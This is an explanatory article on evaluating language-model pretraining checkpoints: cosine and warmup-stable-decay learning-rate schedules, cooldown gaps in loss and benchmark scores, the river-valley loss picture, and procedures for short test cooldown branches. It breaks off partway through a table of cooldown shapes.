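# Judging a language model during training: raw checkpoints, loss curves and learning-rate cooldowns

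## Background: learning rates, checkpoints and cooldowns

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It acquires most of its ability in pretraining, a single long run in which a program shows it a very large body of text and adjusts its weights to improve its predictions. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine the model's output. A run can last for weeks, so the team tests copies of the model from partway through to see how good it has become.

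Tests in the middle of a training run have a known bias caused by the learning rate, the number that sets how far each adjustment moves the weights. While the rate is high, the model predicts text less well than it would after a little more training at a falling rate, so these tests can understate what it has learned.

### A pretraining run and its readings

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that did come next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 2.30 if it was one tenth. Teams report the average loss over many positions. Some instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better for both.

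Training goes in steps. At each step the program draws a batch of text, computes the loss on it, and works out the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise this loss fastest. Then it moves the weights the other way. In its simplest form the update is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\, g_t$$

where $w_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient and $\eta_t$ for the learning rate. (Most teams use a refinement such as AdamW, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight, but the learning rate plays the same part there.) A batch is a tiny sample of the training text, so the gradient is noisy: it gives the right direction for these passages and only roughly the right one for text in general. A high learning rate covers ground quickly, and it also carries more of the noise into the weights.

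*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a real training run of a Japanese open model with 8.6 billion weights. Each step in the first phase used a batch of 512 passages of 4,096 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. The first phase ran for three million steps, or 6.3 trillion tokens, and a second phase with larger batches added 4.2 trillion more. The learning rate rose to 0.0003 over the first 2,000 steps and stayed there for nearly all of the first phase.

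A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in the run. Teams save checkpoints partly to guard against losing work. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports that the team training a Tamil model lost the final checkpoint of its first attempt when the machine shut itself down. Teams also save checkpoints for testing, where they can use training loss, validation loss and benchmark scores. Training loss is already computed at every step. Validation loss is the same quantity on text that the team has kept out of training. Benchmark scores come from running a checkpoint on fixed sets of questions or problems, which takes longer, so teams do it at intervals. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a 1.2-trillion-token run in which the team logged validation loss continuously and, every 50 billion tokens, saved a checkpoint and tested it on five benchmarks.

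Teams use these readings to guide training. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on a model for mathematics and search, lists several uses for them, including detecting regressions and adjusting the data mixture, the order of the data and the timing of the training stages. Its team tested saved checkpoints directly on a fixed suite of tasks. Knowledge and question-answering scores generally improved, though at different times on different benchmarks, while mathematics and coding scores fluctuated more from one checkpoint to the next. The learning rate was constant in this part of the run, so every reading came from a model still training at the full rate.

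### Two schedules

A schedule is the rule that sets the learning rate at each training step. Nearly all schedules begin with a warmup, a short climb from zero to the peak rate, because large updates at the start can destabilize training. Schedules differ in how they change the rate after the warmup.

The cosine schedule was for years the usual choice. After the warmup it lowers the rate gradually along half a cosine wave:

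$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\left(\pi\,\frac{t-T_w}{T-T_w}\right)\right)$$

Here $T_w$ is the last step of the warmup and $T$ is the last step of the run. The final rate $\eta_{\min}$ is typically a tenth of the peak $\eta_{\max}$. The learning rate is then 55% of its peak halfway through the decline and about 19% four fifths of the way through. The loss falls smoothly under this schedule and flattens out towards the end.

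A drawback of the formula is that $T$, the length of the run, must be chosen before training starts, and the choice affects every checkpoint along the way. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCPM*, trained small models of 36 million weights with cosine schedules of several lengths. At each of the four run lengths they tried, the schedule that ended exactly there gave the lowest loss. A model halfway through a long cosine schedule therefore has a higher loss than a model that has taken the same number of steps on a schedule of that length. Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, found the same with a larger model and concluded that mid-run readings under a cosine schedule underestimate the model. Liu and colleagues also point out that an intermediate cosine checkpoint has already gone through part of its learning-rate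 decay. Two checkpoints from one cosine run therefore differ both in how much text the model has seen and in how far the learning rate has fallen, and directly comparing their scores does not separate the two effects.

Hu and colleagues proposed to separate the high-rate part of training from the falling part, and named the result warmup-stable-decay, or WSD. (The shape itself is older; earlier work called it trapezoidal.) In the version with a straight-line decay, as Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, write it, the schedule is

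$$\eta_t = \eta_{\max}\times\begin{cases} t/T_w & t \le T_w\\ 1 & T_w < t \le T_c\\ 1-\dfrac{t-T_c}{T-T_c} & t > T_c\end{cases}$$

The final stretch, from step $T_c$ to step $T$, is the cooldown, also called the decay or annealing phase. Developers don't need to choose $T$ until the cooldown begins, which is much of the schedule's appeal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, calls WSD the emerging standard for pretraining and gives typical proportions of 1 to 5% of the steps for the warmup and the last 10 to 20% for the cooldown. Very long runs can use smaller shares. In the first phase of the LLM-jp-4 run, the cooldown took 100,000 of the three million steps, a little over 3%.

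WSD also lets a team cool a model down without ending the run. The team copies a checkpoint and lowers the learning rate on the copy, while the original continues at the constant rate. The main run is then the trunk, and the copy is a cooled branch. Liu and colleagues did this with their 8.6-billion-weight model, ending branches at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens.

The loss curve under WSD looks odd to anyone used to cosine curves. After the first steep descent, the loss declines slowly for most of the run and stays above that of a cosine run of the same length. It drops sharply when the cooldown starts, usually to about the cosine run's final loss and sometimes below it. Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) studied this drop in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, using a model with 210 million weights and a cooldown over the last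 fifth of the run. They lowered the learning rate along several curves, and each time the validation perplexity followed much the same curve as the learning rate. Benchmark scores can also jump during the cooldown, and on each of the LLM-jp-4 branches they rose rapidly once the decay began.

Many teams also use the cooldown to bring in better data or longer passages, so a drop in loss at the end of a run may not be due to the learning rate alone. The *Agaram 2.5B* team changed the learning rate, data mixture and passage length together, and says it cannot separate the three effects using its loss curve. Experiments such as those of Hägele and colleagues give cleaner evidence of the learning rate's effect. They kept the data mixture the same throughout, and the loss still fell sharply when the learning rate fell.

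### The river-valley picture

Hu and colleagues tracked how much individual weights changed during the training of a model with 2.4 billion weights. The loss fell fast during the cooldown even though the changes were small, whereas it had hardly moved while the learning rate was high and the changes were large.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, answer with a picture of the loss surface. Think of every possible setting of the weights as a place on a map, and of the loss at that setting as the height of the ground. Wen and colleagues conjecture that the ground has the form of a long valley with steep sides, and that a river runs along the floor, descending gently. The height of any point is then the sum of two parts. The river part is the height of the river at that stretch of the valley. The hill part is the extra height from standing up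 on the slope instead of at the water. In a stripped-down version with only two weights, $x$ across the valley and $y$ along it, the loss could be

$$L(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma x^2 - y$$

where $\gamma$ sets the steepness of the sides. The first term is the hill part, which is zero on the river, at $x=0$. The second is the river part, and it goes on falling for as long as $y$ grows.

Training steps are noisy. With a high learning rate, the noise throws the weights from one slope to the other, so at any moment they are likely to be some way up a side and the hill part of the loss is large. The large steps also carry them quickly downstream. A low learning rate keeps the weights near the river, but they move downstream slowly. On this account, the weights make good progress along the river for most of a WSD run, but the loss curve doesn't show much of it because the bouncing keeps the loss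 high. During the cooldown, the swings get smaller and the weights settle towards the valley floor. Most of the hill part disappears, and the loss falls close to the level of the river. The weights also move some way downstream in this phase, since the steps are small but not zero, so the drop reflects some new progress as well as earlier progress becoming visible.

A loss surface over millions of weights is impossible to draw, but one can take a slice through it. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-2, an older language model design, with 124 million weights. One run kept a constant learning rate up to 25 billion tokens. A second run split off from it at 20 billion tokens and cooled down over the next 5 billion. They then took pairs of checkpoints and computed the loss at points on the straight line between them, that is, at the weights

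$$w(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,w_{20} + \alpha\,w_{25}, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

Between the two constant-rate checkpoints, the loss fell and then rose, as it would across a valley with a checkpoint on each slope. Between the start and end of the cooldown, it fell smoothly throughout. The valley picture predicts both results.

Hägele and colleagues had already seen the same smooth descent between checkpoints from before and after a cooldown. Belloni and colleagues repeated both halves of the test and found the valley and the descent in a language model of 160 million weights and in a small image classifier with about 334,000, so the pattern is not limited to language models. Hu and colleagues looked at gradients instead. In a model of 200 million weights, the gradients at successive steps mostly pointed in similar directions once the decay had begun, as one would expect if the weights had stopped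 bouncing and started to descend.

The interpolation test supports the hill part of the story better than the river part. An ordinary round bowl, with the weights bouncing around near the bottom, would also produce a dip in loss between two noisy checkpoints and a smooth fall during a cooldown. But in a bowl, once the bouncing had become steady, training longer at the high rate would bring no further progress. Experiments with repeated cooldowns are better evidence on this point. Hu and colleagues cooled their small model from later and later points on one trunk, and the loss at the end of the cooldown kept improving, in step with cosine runs of matching lengths. The model was therefore making progress on the trunk even where the trunk's own loss barely improved.

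The river valley is still a conjecture. Wen and colleagues use that word, and Song, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Through the River*, call it a common hypothesis on which several groups have converged. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) says only that recent studies "suggest" such a structure. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) recommends the river valley as an intuition, but notes that a simpler, competing theory, for a class of bowl-shaped (convex) functions, predicts the shape of the WSD loss curve without any river. The two accounts explain the same drop in loss during the cooldown with different loss landscapes.

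### Raw checkpoints, cooled checkpoints and the gap between them

A raw checkpoint is one saved while the learning rate is still high, with no cooldown applied. A cooled checkpoint is the one at the end of a cooldown. The difference in loss or score between a raw checkpoint and the cooled checkpoint made from it is the cooldown gap:

$$\text{gap in loss} = L_{\text{raw}} - L_{\text{cooled}}, \qquad \text{gap in score} = S_{\text{cooled}} - S_{\text{raw}}$$

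A positive gap means that the raw reading looked worse than the cooled one. In the river-valley picture, the gap in loss is mostly the hill part, but some of it comes from the extra training during the cooldown. In the GPT-2 experiment, the raw checkpoint had seen 20 billion tokens and the cooled one 25 billion. Checkpoints from the middle of a cosine run fall between raw and cooled, and later ones are closer to cooled.

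The gap differs from checkpoint noise, the scatter in scores between neighbouring checkpoints that the ZGCM-1 team saw in mathematics and coding. Averaging the scores of several raw checkpoints reduces the scatter but not the gap, because none of those checkpoints has had a cooldown.

A team can't work out what a run has learned by adding a constant to its raw loss, because the hill part of the loss depends on the learning rate. Of two runs, the one with the higher rate may have the worse current loss and still be further down the river. A flat stretch in the loss is also ambiguous, because the weights may have stalled or may be moving steadily downstream while noise hides their progress. Song and colleagues count this among the main limitations of WSD, since it is hard to judge how good the model is, or to forecast where it will end up, before the decay begins.

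## How benchmark scores change when a checkpoint is cooled

Like the raw loss, benchmark scores change when the learning rate falls, so they aren't necessarily a steadier guide to how good a model is before the decay begins. The size of the change depends heavily on the benchmark. A score can more than double on one test and barely change, or drop slightly, on another.

### Scores before and after

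In *Big difference between the before-cooldown-ckpt and the final checkpoint in the results*, siqi-zz, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, ran six benchmarks on the pre-cooldown and final checkpoints of StableLM 2, an open model with 1.6 billion weights. The two rows of scores are unlabeled, but the user wrote that the final checkpoint did much better, so the higher row must be the cooled one. The user asked whether the cooldown had involved any special strategy, and it is unclear whether the developer also changed the data for it.

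Covenant-72B is a model with 72 billion weights that independent participants trained together over the internet. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) give its scores immediately before and after a final training phase of 14.2 billion tokens. The main phase used ordinary web text, but the final phase used a different mix: about 27% instruction data (requests paired with good answers), 20% synthetic web text, 15% code, 13% mathematics and 25% web text of the earlier kind.

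| | StableLM 2 1.6B, tested by siqi-zz | Covenant-72B, tested by Lidin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Did the data also change? | Not stated | Yes |
| Checkpoint used as "before" | Last one before the cooldown | End of a cosine schedule, so already largely cooled |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 30.0 → 39.8 | 62.5 → 67.1 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 7.4 → 17.3 | – |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 38.4 → 43.5 | 56.4 → 56.8 |
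| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | – | 81.2 → 80.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 67.6 → 70.3 | 81.4 → 80.6 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 62.0 → 64.2 | 75.7 → 75.9 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 34.9 → 36.6 | – |
| PIQA (everyday physical sense) | – | 82.2 → 81.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science facts) | – | 44.4 → 44.0 |

Cooling changes scores on exam questions (MMLU) and mathematics the most. On StableLM 2, both rose by almost 10 points, while HellaSwag and WinoGrande rose by 2 or 3. The MMLU gain is larger than it looks because the questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25. The raw checkpoint was 5 points above guessing and the cooled one almost 15. On Covenant-72B, only MMLU changed by more than a point, and four of the other six scores fell slightly. Liu and colleagues report a similar pattern late in the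 LLM-jp-4 run, where GSM8K and a set of hard reasoning problems improved most once learning-rate decay began.

Mathematics scores may change so much partly because the answers are long. In HellaSwag the model ranks a few given endings, whereas in GSM8K it has to write out a solution, and one bad step usually spoils the result. A small improvement at each step can therefore raise the score a lot. For example, if a solution takes eight steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it solves 0.90⁸, or 43%, of the problems. At 93% per step it solves 56%.

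The "before" checkpoint in the Covenant figures isn't raw, because the main phase had already lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. The team then briefly raised it again and lowered it quickly on the new mixture. Most of the cooldown gap had probably closed before the first reading, so the 4.6-point difference on MMLU more likely comes from the new text than from the cooldown.

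### New data or a lower learning rate?

The same doubt applies to any jump in scores when the cooldown also introduces better training text. If that text caused the jump, the raw checkpoint's score was a fair measure of what the model had learned by then, and the model learned something new during the cooldown.

Changing the data during a cooldown can greatly affect benchmark scores, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Index SLM Technical Report*. They trained a Chinese and English model with 1.9 billion weights at a constant learning rate, then split two branches off the same checkpoint and cooled each over 50,000 steps, or about 200 billion tokens. Both branches raised the share of books, encyclopedias and academic papers, and they differed only in that one also included 7% instruction data. That branch scored 51.2 on MMLU against 43.8 for the other, 28.9 against 12.8 on GSM8K,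 and 59.6 against 42.8 on ARC-Challenge. Both branches followed the same learning-rate schedule, so the learning rate can't explain these differences.

On HellaSwag, by contrast, the branch with instruction data scored lower than the one without it (57.8 versus 63.2). That result looks fragile, because Li and colleagues also released two full models that differ in the same respect, and the one with instruction data scored higher (80.7 versus 62.6).

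If 7% instruction data can add 7 points of MMLU to a small model, 27% could plausibly add Covenant's 4.6 points to a large one. Some of the gain may come from training on text formatted like the test questions, since instruction data contains many requests followed by short answers. Li and colleagues describe instruction data as inflating benchmark scores.

The falling learning rate may also have contributed to the gain in this experiment, since MMLU rose sharply at the start of the decay in both branches, including the one without instruction data. But that branch also used a richer data mixture than the constant-rate phase, so its gain can't be attributed to the learning rate alone.

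To separate the two causes, a team would need four versions of one model, all with the same number of tokens: constant rate on the old data, falling rate on the old data, constant rate on the new data, and falling rate on the new data. With $S$ for the score, the total change splits into three parts:

$$S_{\text{fall,new}} - S_{\text{const,old}} = \underbrace{(S_{\text{fall,old}} - S_{\text{const,old}})}_{\text{learning rate}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{const,new}} - S_{\text{const,old}})}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{interaction}}$$

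The interaction $I$ is the effect of making both changes together minus the sum of their separate effects. Comparing scores before and after a cooldown gives only the total effect, which also includes the benefit of the extra tokens seen during the cooldown. None of the teams discussed here filled in all four cells for one model, though several filled in two that differ only in the learning rate.

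*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) compares a schedule that stays at the peak learning rate to the end with a WSD schedule that decays to zero, using models of 1 billion and 8 billion weights. In one set of experiments, models on both schedules trained on the same educational web text throughout. In another, both were pretrained at a constant rate and then moved to a richer data mixture, on which one kept the rate constant and the other lowered it to zero. The models are compared at equal numbers of tokens, so neither has the benefit of extra training.

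In *WSM*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Ling-mini, a model that has 16.3 billion weights and uses 1.4 billion of them for any one token. After 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, they switched to high-quality data for another 400 billion tokens and split the run into two branches, decaying the learning rate in one and keeping it at its full value in the other. The decayed branch reached an average score of 62.7 at its best, and a single checkpoint from the constant-rate branch scored 60.3. The two checkpoints may not have seen equal amounts of the new data, so this comparison is looser than those of Yano and colleagues.

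| Comparison | Data in both runs | Extra loss at the constant rate | Average score gained by lowering the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights, Yano and colleagues | Old data throughout | 0.071 | +0.5 |
| 8 billion weights, Yano and colleagues | Old data throughout | 0.113 | +0.8 |
| 1 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens, Yano and colleagues | Old data throughout | 0.048 | +1.5 |
| 1 billion weights, Yano and colleagues | New data at the end | 0.062 | +0.1 |
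| 8 billion weights, Yano and colleagues | New data at the end | 0.102 | +2.1 |
| 1 billion weights, 2.5 trillion tokens, Yano and colleagues | New data at the end | 0.055 | −1.3 |
| Ling-mini, Tian and colleagues | New data at the end | – | +2.3 |

Yano and colleagues found a lower loss after a decay in every case they measured. Benchmark scores usually rose too, but by a point or two at most, and in one case the constant-rate model scored higher. These changes are much smaller than the 10 points StableLM 2 gained on MMLU and GSM8K. This evidence suggests that lowering the learning rate alone raises average scores modestly, and that very large jumps probably require new data as well.

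That conclusion depends on the choice of benchmarks. For the runs on old data, Yano and colleagues averaged seven tests of question answering and common sense, including HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande and OpenBookQA. Scores on those tests hardly changed for Covenant-72B. The average left out MMLU and GSM8K, so a large effect on exam questions or mathematics could have gone unnoticed. GSM8K was one of the five tests for the runs with new data. For Ling-mini, the gap was about 3.2 points in code, 2.4 in mathematics, 1.9 in professional knowledge and 1.6 in general knowledge. The order is similar to that for StableLM 2, but the largest and smallest gaps are much closer together.

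The effects of data and learning-rate schedule also depend on each other. Li and colleagues ran cosine and WSD schedules, each with and without more curated text in the last tenth of training. WSD with the curated text gave the best average score, 38.1. Under the cosine schedule, adding the same text lowered the score slightly. They guess that the model needs time to adjust to a new mixture and that the learning rate at the end of a cosine run is too low for it to do so. The comparison provides little evidence about raw checkpoints, since all four runs had finished their decay, but it suggests that new text helps more when it is added while the learning rate is high.

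*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* supports the same conclusion. With a small amount of mathematical text as the target, lowering the learning rate over the last 10% of training worked far better than lowering it over the whole run. The gain was equivalent to having about 28 times as much of that text. A cooldown is thus an unusually good time to teach a model something new, which makes the objection stronger. It also means that part of the jump comes from the interaction between the two causes, and no experiment could divide that part between them except by convention.

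But some evidence suggests that comparing runs before a cooldown can be misleading. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes runs trained for 2 trillion tokens with peak learning rates of 0.0003 and 0.0006. Each rate was then lowered to zero over 100 billion high-quality tokens. The higher-rate run was worse before this last stage but improved more during it, and the two finished at 73.8 and 73.9 on the same set of tests. On GSM8K, which was not in that set, the higher-rate run finished 2.8 points ahead. Both runs received the new data, so the data alone doesn't explain why one gained more. The 100 billion high-quality tokens may have erased a real difference, but the river-valley picture also predicts this result, since a cooldown removes the hill part of the loss.

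### Which predictions improve

Little is known about what changes inside a model during a cooldown. Dremov and colleagues looked for improvements in the quality of the model's internal features but reached no useful conclusion. Their main results concern validation loss, and they leave the effect on benchmark tasks to later work.

Wen and colleagues report that the constant-rate phase learns predictable tokens, while the decay phase is better at learning uncertain ones. Predictable tokens follow almost certainly from the text before them, such as the name of a capital city after a sentence that asks for it, and they often carry facts. An uncertain token, such as the first word of a new paragraph, could reasonably be many things. They propose that the predictable tokens form the river and the uncertain ones form the steep sides of the valley. To support this, they use a toy model that predicts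 each token from the one before it, and find that its loss surface has the shape of a river valley.

A case with only two possible next tokens shows why this might happen. Let the first token follow with true frequency $p$, and let the model give it the probability $q = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is a single adjustable weight. The average loss is

$$L(z) = -p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

If $p = 1$, this becomes $\ln(1+e^{-z})$, which keeps falling for as long as $z$ grows. There is no lowest point to overshoot, and large steps are an advantage. If $p$ lies between 0 and 1, there is a best value of $z$, the one at which $q = p$. Each training example pulls $z$ up or down from there, depending on which token happened to come next. With plain gradient steps on one example at a time and a small constant learning rate $\eta$, the weight keeps jittering around the best value, and the jitter adds on average

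$$\text{extra loss} \approx \frac{\eta\,p(1-p)}{4}$$

The extra loss is about 25 times as large for an even split ($p = 0.5$) as for a nearly certain token ($p = 0.99$). It is proportional to the learning rate, so a cooldown to zero removes it.

If large models behave like this, the raw checkpoint would already do well on the predictable tokens, and the cooldown would mainly correct the odds among several plausible continuations. Facts that the raw model has learned but can't yet use would not account for most of the gap in loss. "Hidden" progress would then mean improvement on the predictable tokens, which is hard to see in the overall loss because the uncertain tokens keep the average high.

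The rise in MMLU on StableLM 2 doesn't fit this finding well, because MMLU is largely a test of facts. New data would explain the rise, but so would small changes in probability on questions the model nearly got right. A model that gives 41% to a wrong answer and 40% to the right one scores nothing on that question, and a slight correction earns it the full mark. Wen and colleagues studied token prediction, not question answering, so their finding cannot show which explanation is right.

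### From loss to score

A team that knew a run's cooled loss could use it to predict the cooled benchmark score, but only if raw and cooled checkpoints lie on the same curve relating loss to score. Dremov and colleagues cite earlier work by Du and colleagues for a link between loss and benchmark performance, but such a link might hold for finished models and not for raw checkpoints.

A recent result on different kinds of training data has the same limit. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models of 14 million to 600 million weights on fresh, repeated and paraphrased text. They report that an improvement in validation loss carries over to benchmark scores across all of these settings. But every run used a cosine decay, so none of the models was a constant-rate checkpoint.

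The results of Yano and colleagues allow a rough test of whether score depends on loss alone. They trained seven versions of the 8-billion-weight model on the same text, one at a constant learning rate and six with some form of decay. The constant-rate version had the highest loss by more than 0.1, so it should have scored lowest if only loss mattered. It scored 1.0 to 1.5 points higher than all four versions with a cosine or straight-line decline, and below only the two WSD versions. Among the 1-billion-weight models, the constant-rate version scored higher than two of the six versions with decay.

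Tian and colleagues found a mismatch in the same direction. They averaged the weights of several checkpoints from their constant-rate branch and compared the result with the decayed branch. The averaged model had a slightly higher loss, 0.697 against 0.675, but the best averaged model scored 1.3 points higher on benchmarks. So a model trained at a constant rate seems able to do better on benchmarks than its loss would suggest. The token-level account would explain this if the extra loss is mostly on uncertain tokens and few benchmark questions depend on those tokens.

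The evidence is thin, however. The six decayed versions of the 8-billion-weight model had losses within 0.02 of one another, but their average scores spanned 2.3 points. With that much variation, seven models are too few to draw one curve, let alone two. For now, a team that wants a cooled model's benchmark scores should run the benchmarks on it instead of inferring the scores from its loss.

### Checkpoint noise

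Some of this variation would appear even between neighbouring checkpoints of a single run. For example, during the first trillion tokens of the Index run, scores oscillated around 26 on MMLU and 27 on C-Eval, a Chinese examination benchmark. A gain or loss between two checkpoints from that period might therefore be meaningless.

Averaging the scores of $k$ neighbouring checkpoints divides the typical size of this scatter by $\sqrt{k}$ if the scatter is independent between checkpoints, but does not change the cooldown gap.

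Noise can also hide a real gap between raw and cooled scores or create a false one. If raw and cooled scores each have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between one raw and one cooled score has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. A team would then need 32 independent pairs for a true gap of 0.5 points to be two standard errors from zero. The half-point difference in Yano and colleagues' smallest model and the falls of 0.3 to 0.8 points on Covenant-72B each come from a single pair, so they could easily be noise. A rise of nearly 10 points is too large to be explained by this much scatter.

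Benchmark scores can also change a lot at a constant learning rate for reasons other than noise. Between 1.0 and 1.2 trillion tokens, the Index model rose from about 26 to 33 on MMLU and from about 27 to 36 on C-Eval, although the learning rate and data mixture stayed the same. Li and colleagues have no firm explanation. The rise does show that a raw checkpoint's benchmark score can reflect real progress, and that it may do so all at once after a long flat stretch.

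### The reading lag

A gap of a few points may be trivial or serious, depending on how fast the scores are rising. The reading lag expresses it in training tokens, as the amount of further training after which raw scores reach a level that a cooled checkpoint would show now. If $g$ is the cooldown gap in points and $s$ is the rate at which raw scores rise, then roughly

$$\text{lag} \approx \frac{g}{s}$$

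If a raw checkpoint scores 50 and a cooldown raises that to 53, the gap is 3 points. If the run's raw scores rise by 1 point per trillion tokens, the lag is about 3 trillion tokens, because the raw scores need that much more training to reach 53. A short cooldown could have reached it almost at once.

The cooldown uses some tokens too, and an exact figure would subtract them. A cooldown as long as the one in the first phase of LLM-jp-4 takes about 0.2 trillion, which would bring the lag down to 2.8 trillion. A more important correction comes from the flattening of most score curves. If scores rise with the logarithm of the number of tokens and the run has reached 6 trillion, a current slope of 1 point per trillion gives

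$$\text{lag} = 6\,(e^{3/6} - 1) \approx 3.9 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

because the later points take longer to earn than the next one.

The choice of gap matters just as much. With the positive gaps that Yano and colleagues measured, 0.1 to 2.1 points, the simple formula gives 0.1 to 2.1 trillion tokens at the same slope. The slope can also change abruptly. While MMLU was flat in the first trillion tokens of the Index run, the formula would have required dividing by zero, and any gap would have lasted until the plateau ended. The score then rose at about 35 points per trillion tokens, a rate at which raw readings would have closed a 3-point gap in less than 0.1 trillion tokens.

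The same calculation works for loss, which changes more smoothly. In the scaling law that Qin and colleagues fitted to their models, the part of the loss that more fresh data can remove is

$$\frac{16{,}597}{D^{\,0.435}}$$

where $D$ is the number of tokens. At 30 billion tokens it is about 0.46. Yano and colleagues found a gap of about 0.07 in their smaller model. On this curve, a run that is 0.07 behind at 30 billion tokens catches up at about 44 billion, a lag of 14 billion. At 300 billion tokens the curve is much flatter, and the same gap would mean a lag of more than 700 billion. These are illustrations only, since the law and the gap come from different models and different text, and the second figure lies well beyond the range of the fit. The gap may also shrink as training goes on. In the 2-trillion-token run of Yano and colleagues it was 0.048, which would make the lag shorter than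 a constant gap implies.

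## Training a short cooldown branch to test a run

A team can avoid the reading lag by testing a cooled branch instead of the trunk, though this takes some extra training. The branch's score also depends on how the team runs the cooldown, so scores from two branches are comparable only if their cooldowns were alike.

### The procedure

1. Choose the token count at which the reading should apply and the length of the cooldown. To get a reading at 2.1 trillion tokens with a cooldown of 0.2 trillion, the branch has to leave the trunk at 1.9 trillion.
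2. At that point, save the weights, the place in the training data and the state of the optimizer, the program that turns gradients into updates. AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to scale each step.
3. Load everything into a second training job. Lower the learning rate step by step to zero or near it, on the same data mixture as before.
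4. Test the checkpoint at the end of the cooldown.
5. Continue the trunk from the saved state at the full rate.

With spare machines, the team can run the trunk and the branch at the same time. It can also cool an old checkpoint long after the trunk has trained past it, as Hägele and colleagues point out in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*. The team can therefore use less compute by keeping many raw checkpoints and cooling only the interesting ones.

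Losing the optimizer state does little harm. Dremov and colleagues reset it at the start of some cooldowns, and with one of the best-performing shapes the result was only slightly worse. This is probably because the optimizer's running averages of past gradients depend mostly on recent steps. At the common settings they used, an old gradient loses half its influence on the slower average in about 14 steps, so the average is soon rebuilt after a reset.

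A cooldown advances the model less than its token count suggests. In the river-valley theory of Wen and colleagues, progress along the river is proportional to the sum of the learning rates over all steps. With the decay used for LLM-jp-4, the average rate during the cooldown is a third of the peak. A branch that runs from 1.89 to 2.10 trillion tokens would therefore end about as far along the river as the trunk is at 1.96 trillion.

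### How long the cooldown should be

The two-weight valley from the background section shows why a cooldown can be too short. With $x$ as the distance from the river, $\gamma$ as the steepness of the sides and $\varepsilon_t$ as the noise in the gradient, each step gives

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t\gamma)\,x_t + \eta_t\,\varepsilon_t$$

The first term shrinks the weights' starting distance, leaving roughly $e^{-\gamma\sum\eta_t}$ of it by the end of the cooldown. The second term adds new bouncing, which fades as the learning rate falls. If a team cut the rate to zero at once, the weights would stay where they were on the slope, because they need enough steps at a high enough rate to come down.

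A real loss surface is steeper in some directions than in others. Weights should settle faster in the steeper directions, so the first part of a cooldown should bring most of the gain. The number of steps needed depends on $\gamma$ and $\eta$, not directly on how long the trunk has run, so a long run should need a smaller share of its steps for the cooldown.

Hägele and colleagues' experiments roughly fit this. In a model with 124 million weights, a cooldown began to beat the cosine schedule when its length reached somewhere between 10 and 20% of the steps, and lengthening it beyond about 20% helped little. In a longer run of 200,000 steps with a 210-million-weight model, a cooldown of only 10,000 steps (5%) nearly matched the cosine schedule. Wen and colleagues found almost identical final losses for cooldowns of 8 to 12%.

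Liu and colleagues got a different result when they tested schedules at a smaller scale before the main LLM-jp-4 run. They report that a 20,000-step decay already beat the cosine schedule at the 100,000-step scale. When they extended the experiment to 500,000 steps, or about 2 trillion tokens, performance kept improving with longer decays over the whole range they tried.

A developer who wants the best possible final model has reason to follow that result, but a test branch can afford to leave a little loss behind, provided every branch leaves about the same amount. Short cooldowns also do well on benchmarks. Hägele and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion weights on 460 billion tokens and cooled it along a straight line over different shares of the run:

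| Share of the run | Tokens in the cooldown | Average of eight benchmarks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23 billion | 47.84 | 31.65 |
| 10% | 46 billion | 47.98 | 31.78 |
| 20% | 92 billion | 47.92 | 31.84 |

The longest cooldown used four times as many tokens as the shortest but raised the average by less than a tenth of a point. But this model was weak, scoring only 7 points above guessing on MMLU, and a stronger one might gain more on exam questions or mathematics from a long cooldown.

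### Shape and final rate

The learning rate can fall early or late in the cooldown. In the table below, $x$ runs from 0 at the start of the cooldown to 1 at the end, and learning rates are given as percentages of the peak. The first six shapes come from Dremov and colleagues. The last comes from Wen and colleagues and ends at a tenth of the peak.

| Shape | Formula | Halfway | Three quarters through | Average |
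|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $1-x$ | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Cosine | $\tfrac12(1+\cos\pi x)$ | 50% | 15% | 50% |
| Mirror cosine | $2(1-x)-\tfrac12(1+\cos\pi x)$ | 50% | 35% | 50% |
| Square | $1-x^2$ | 75% | 44% | 67% |
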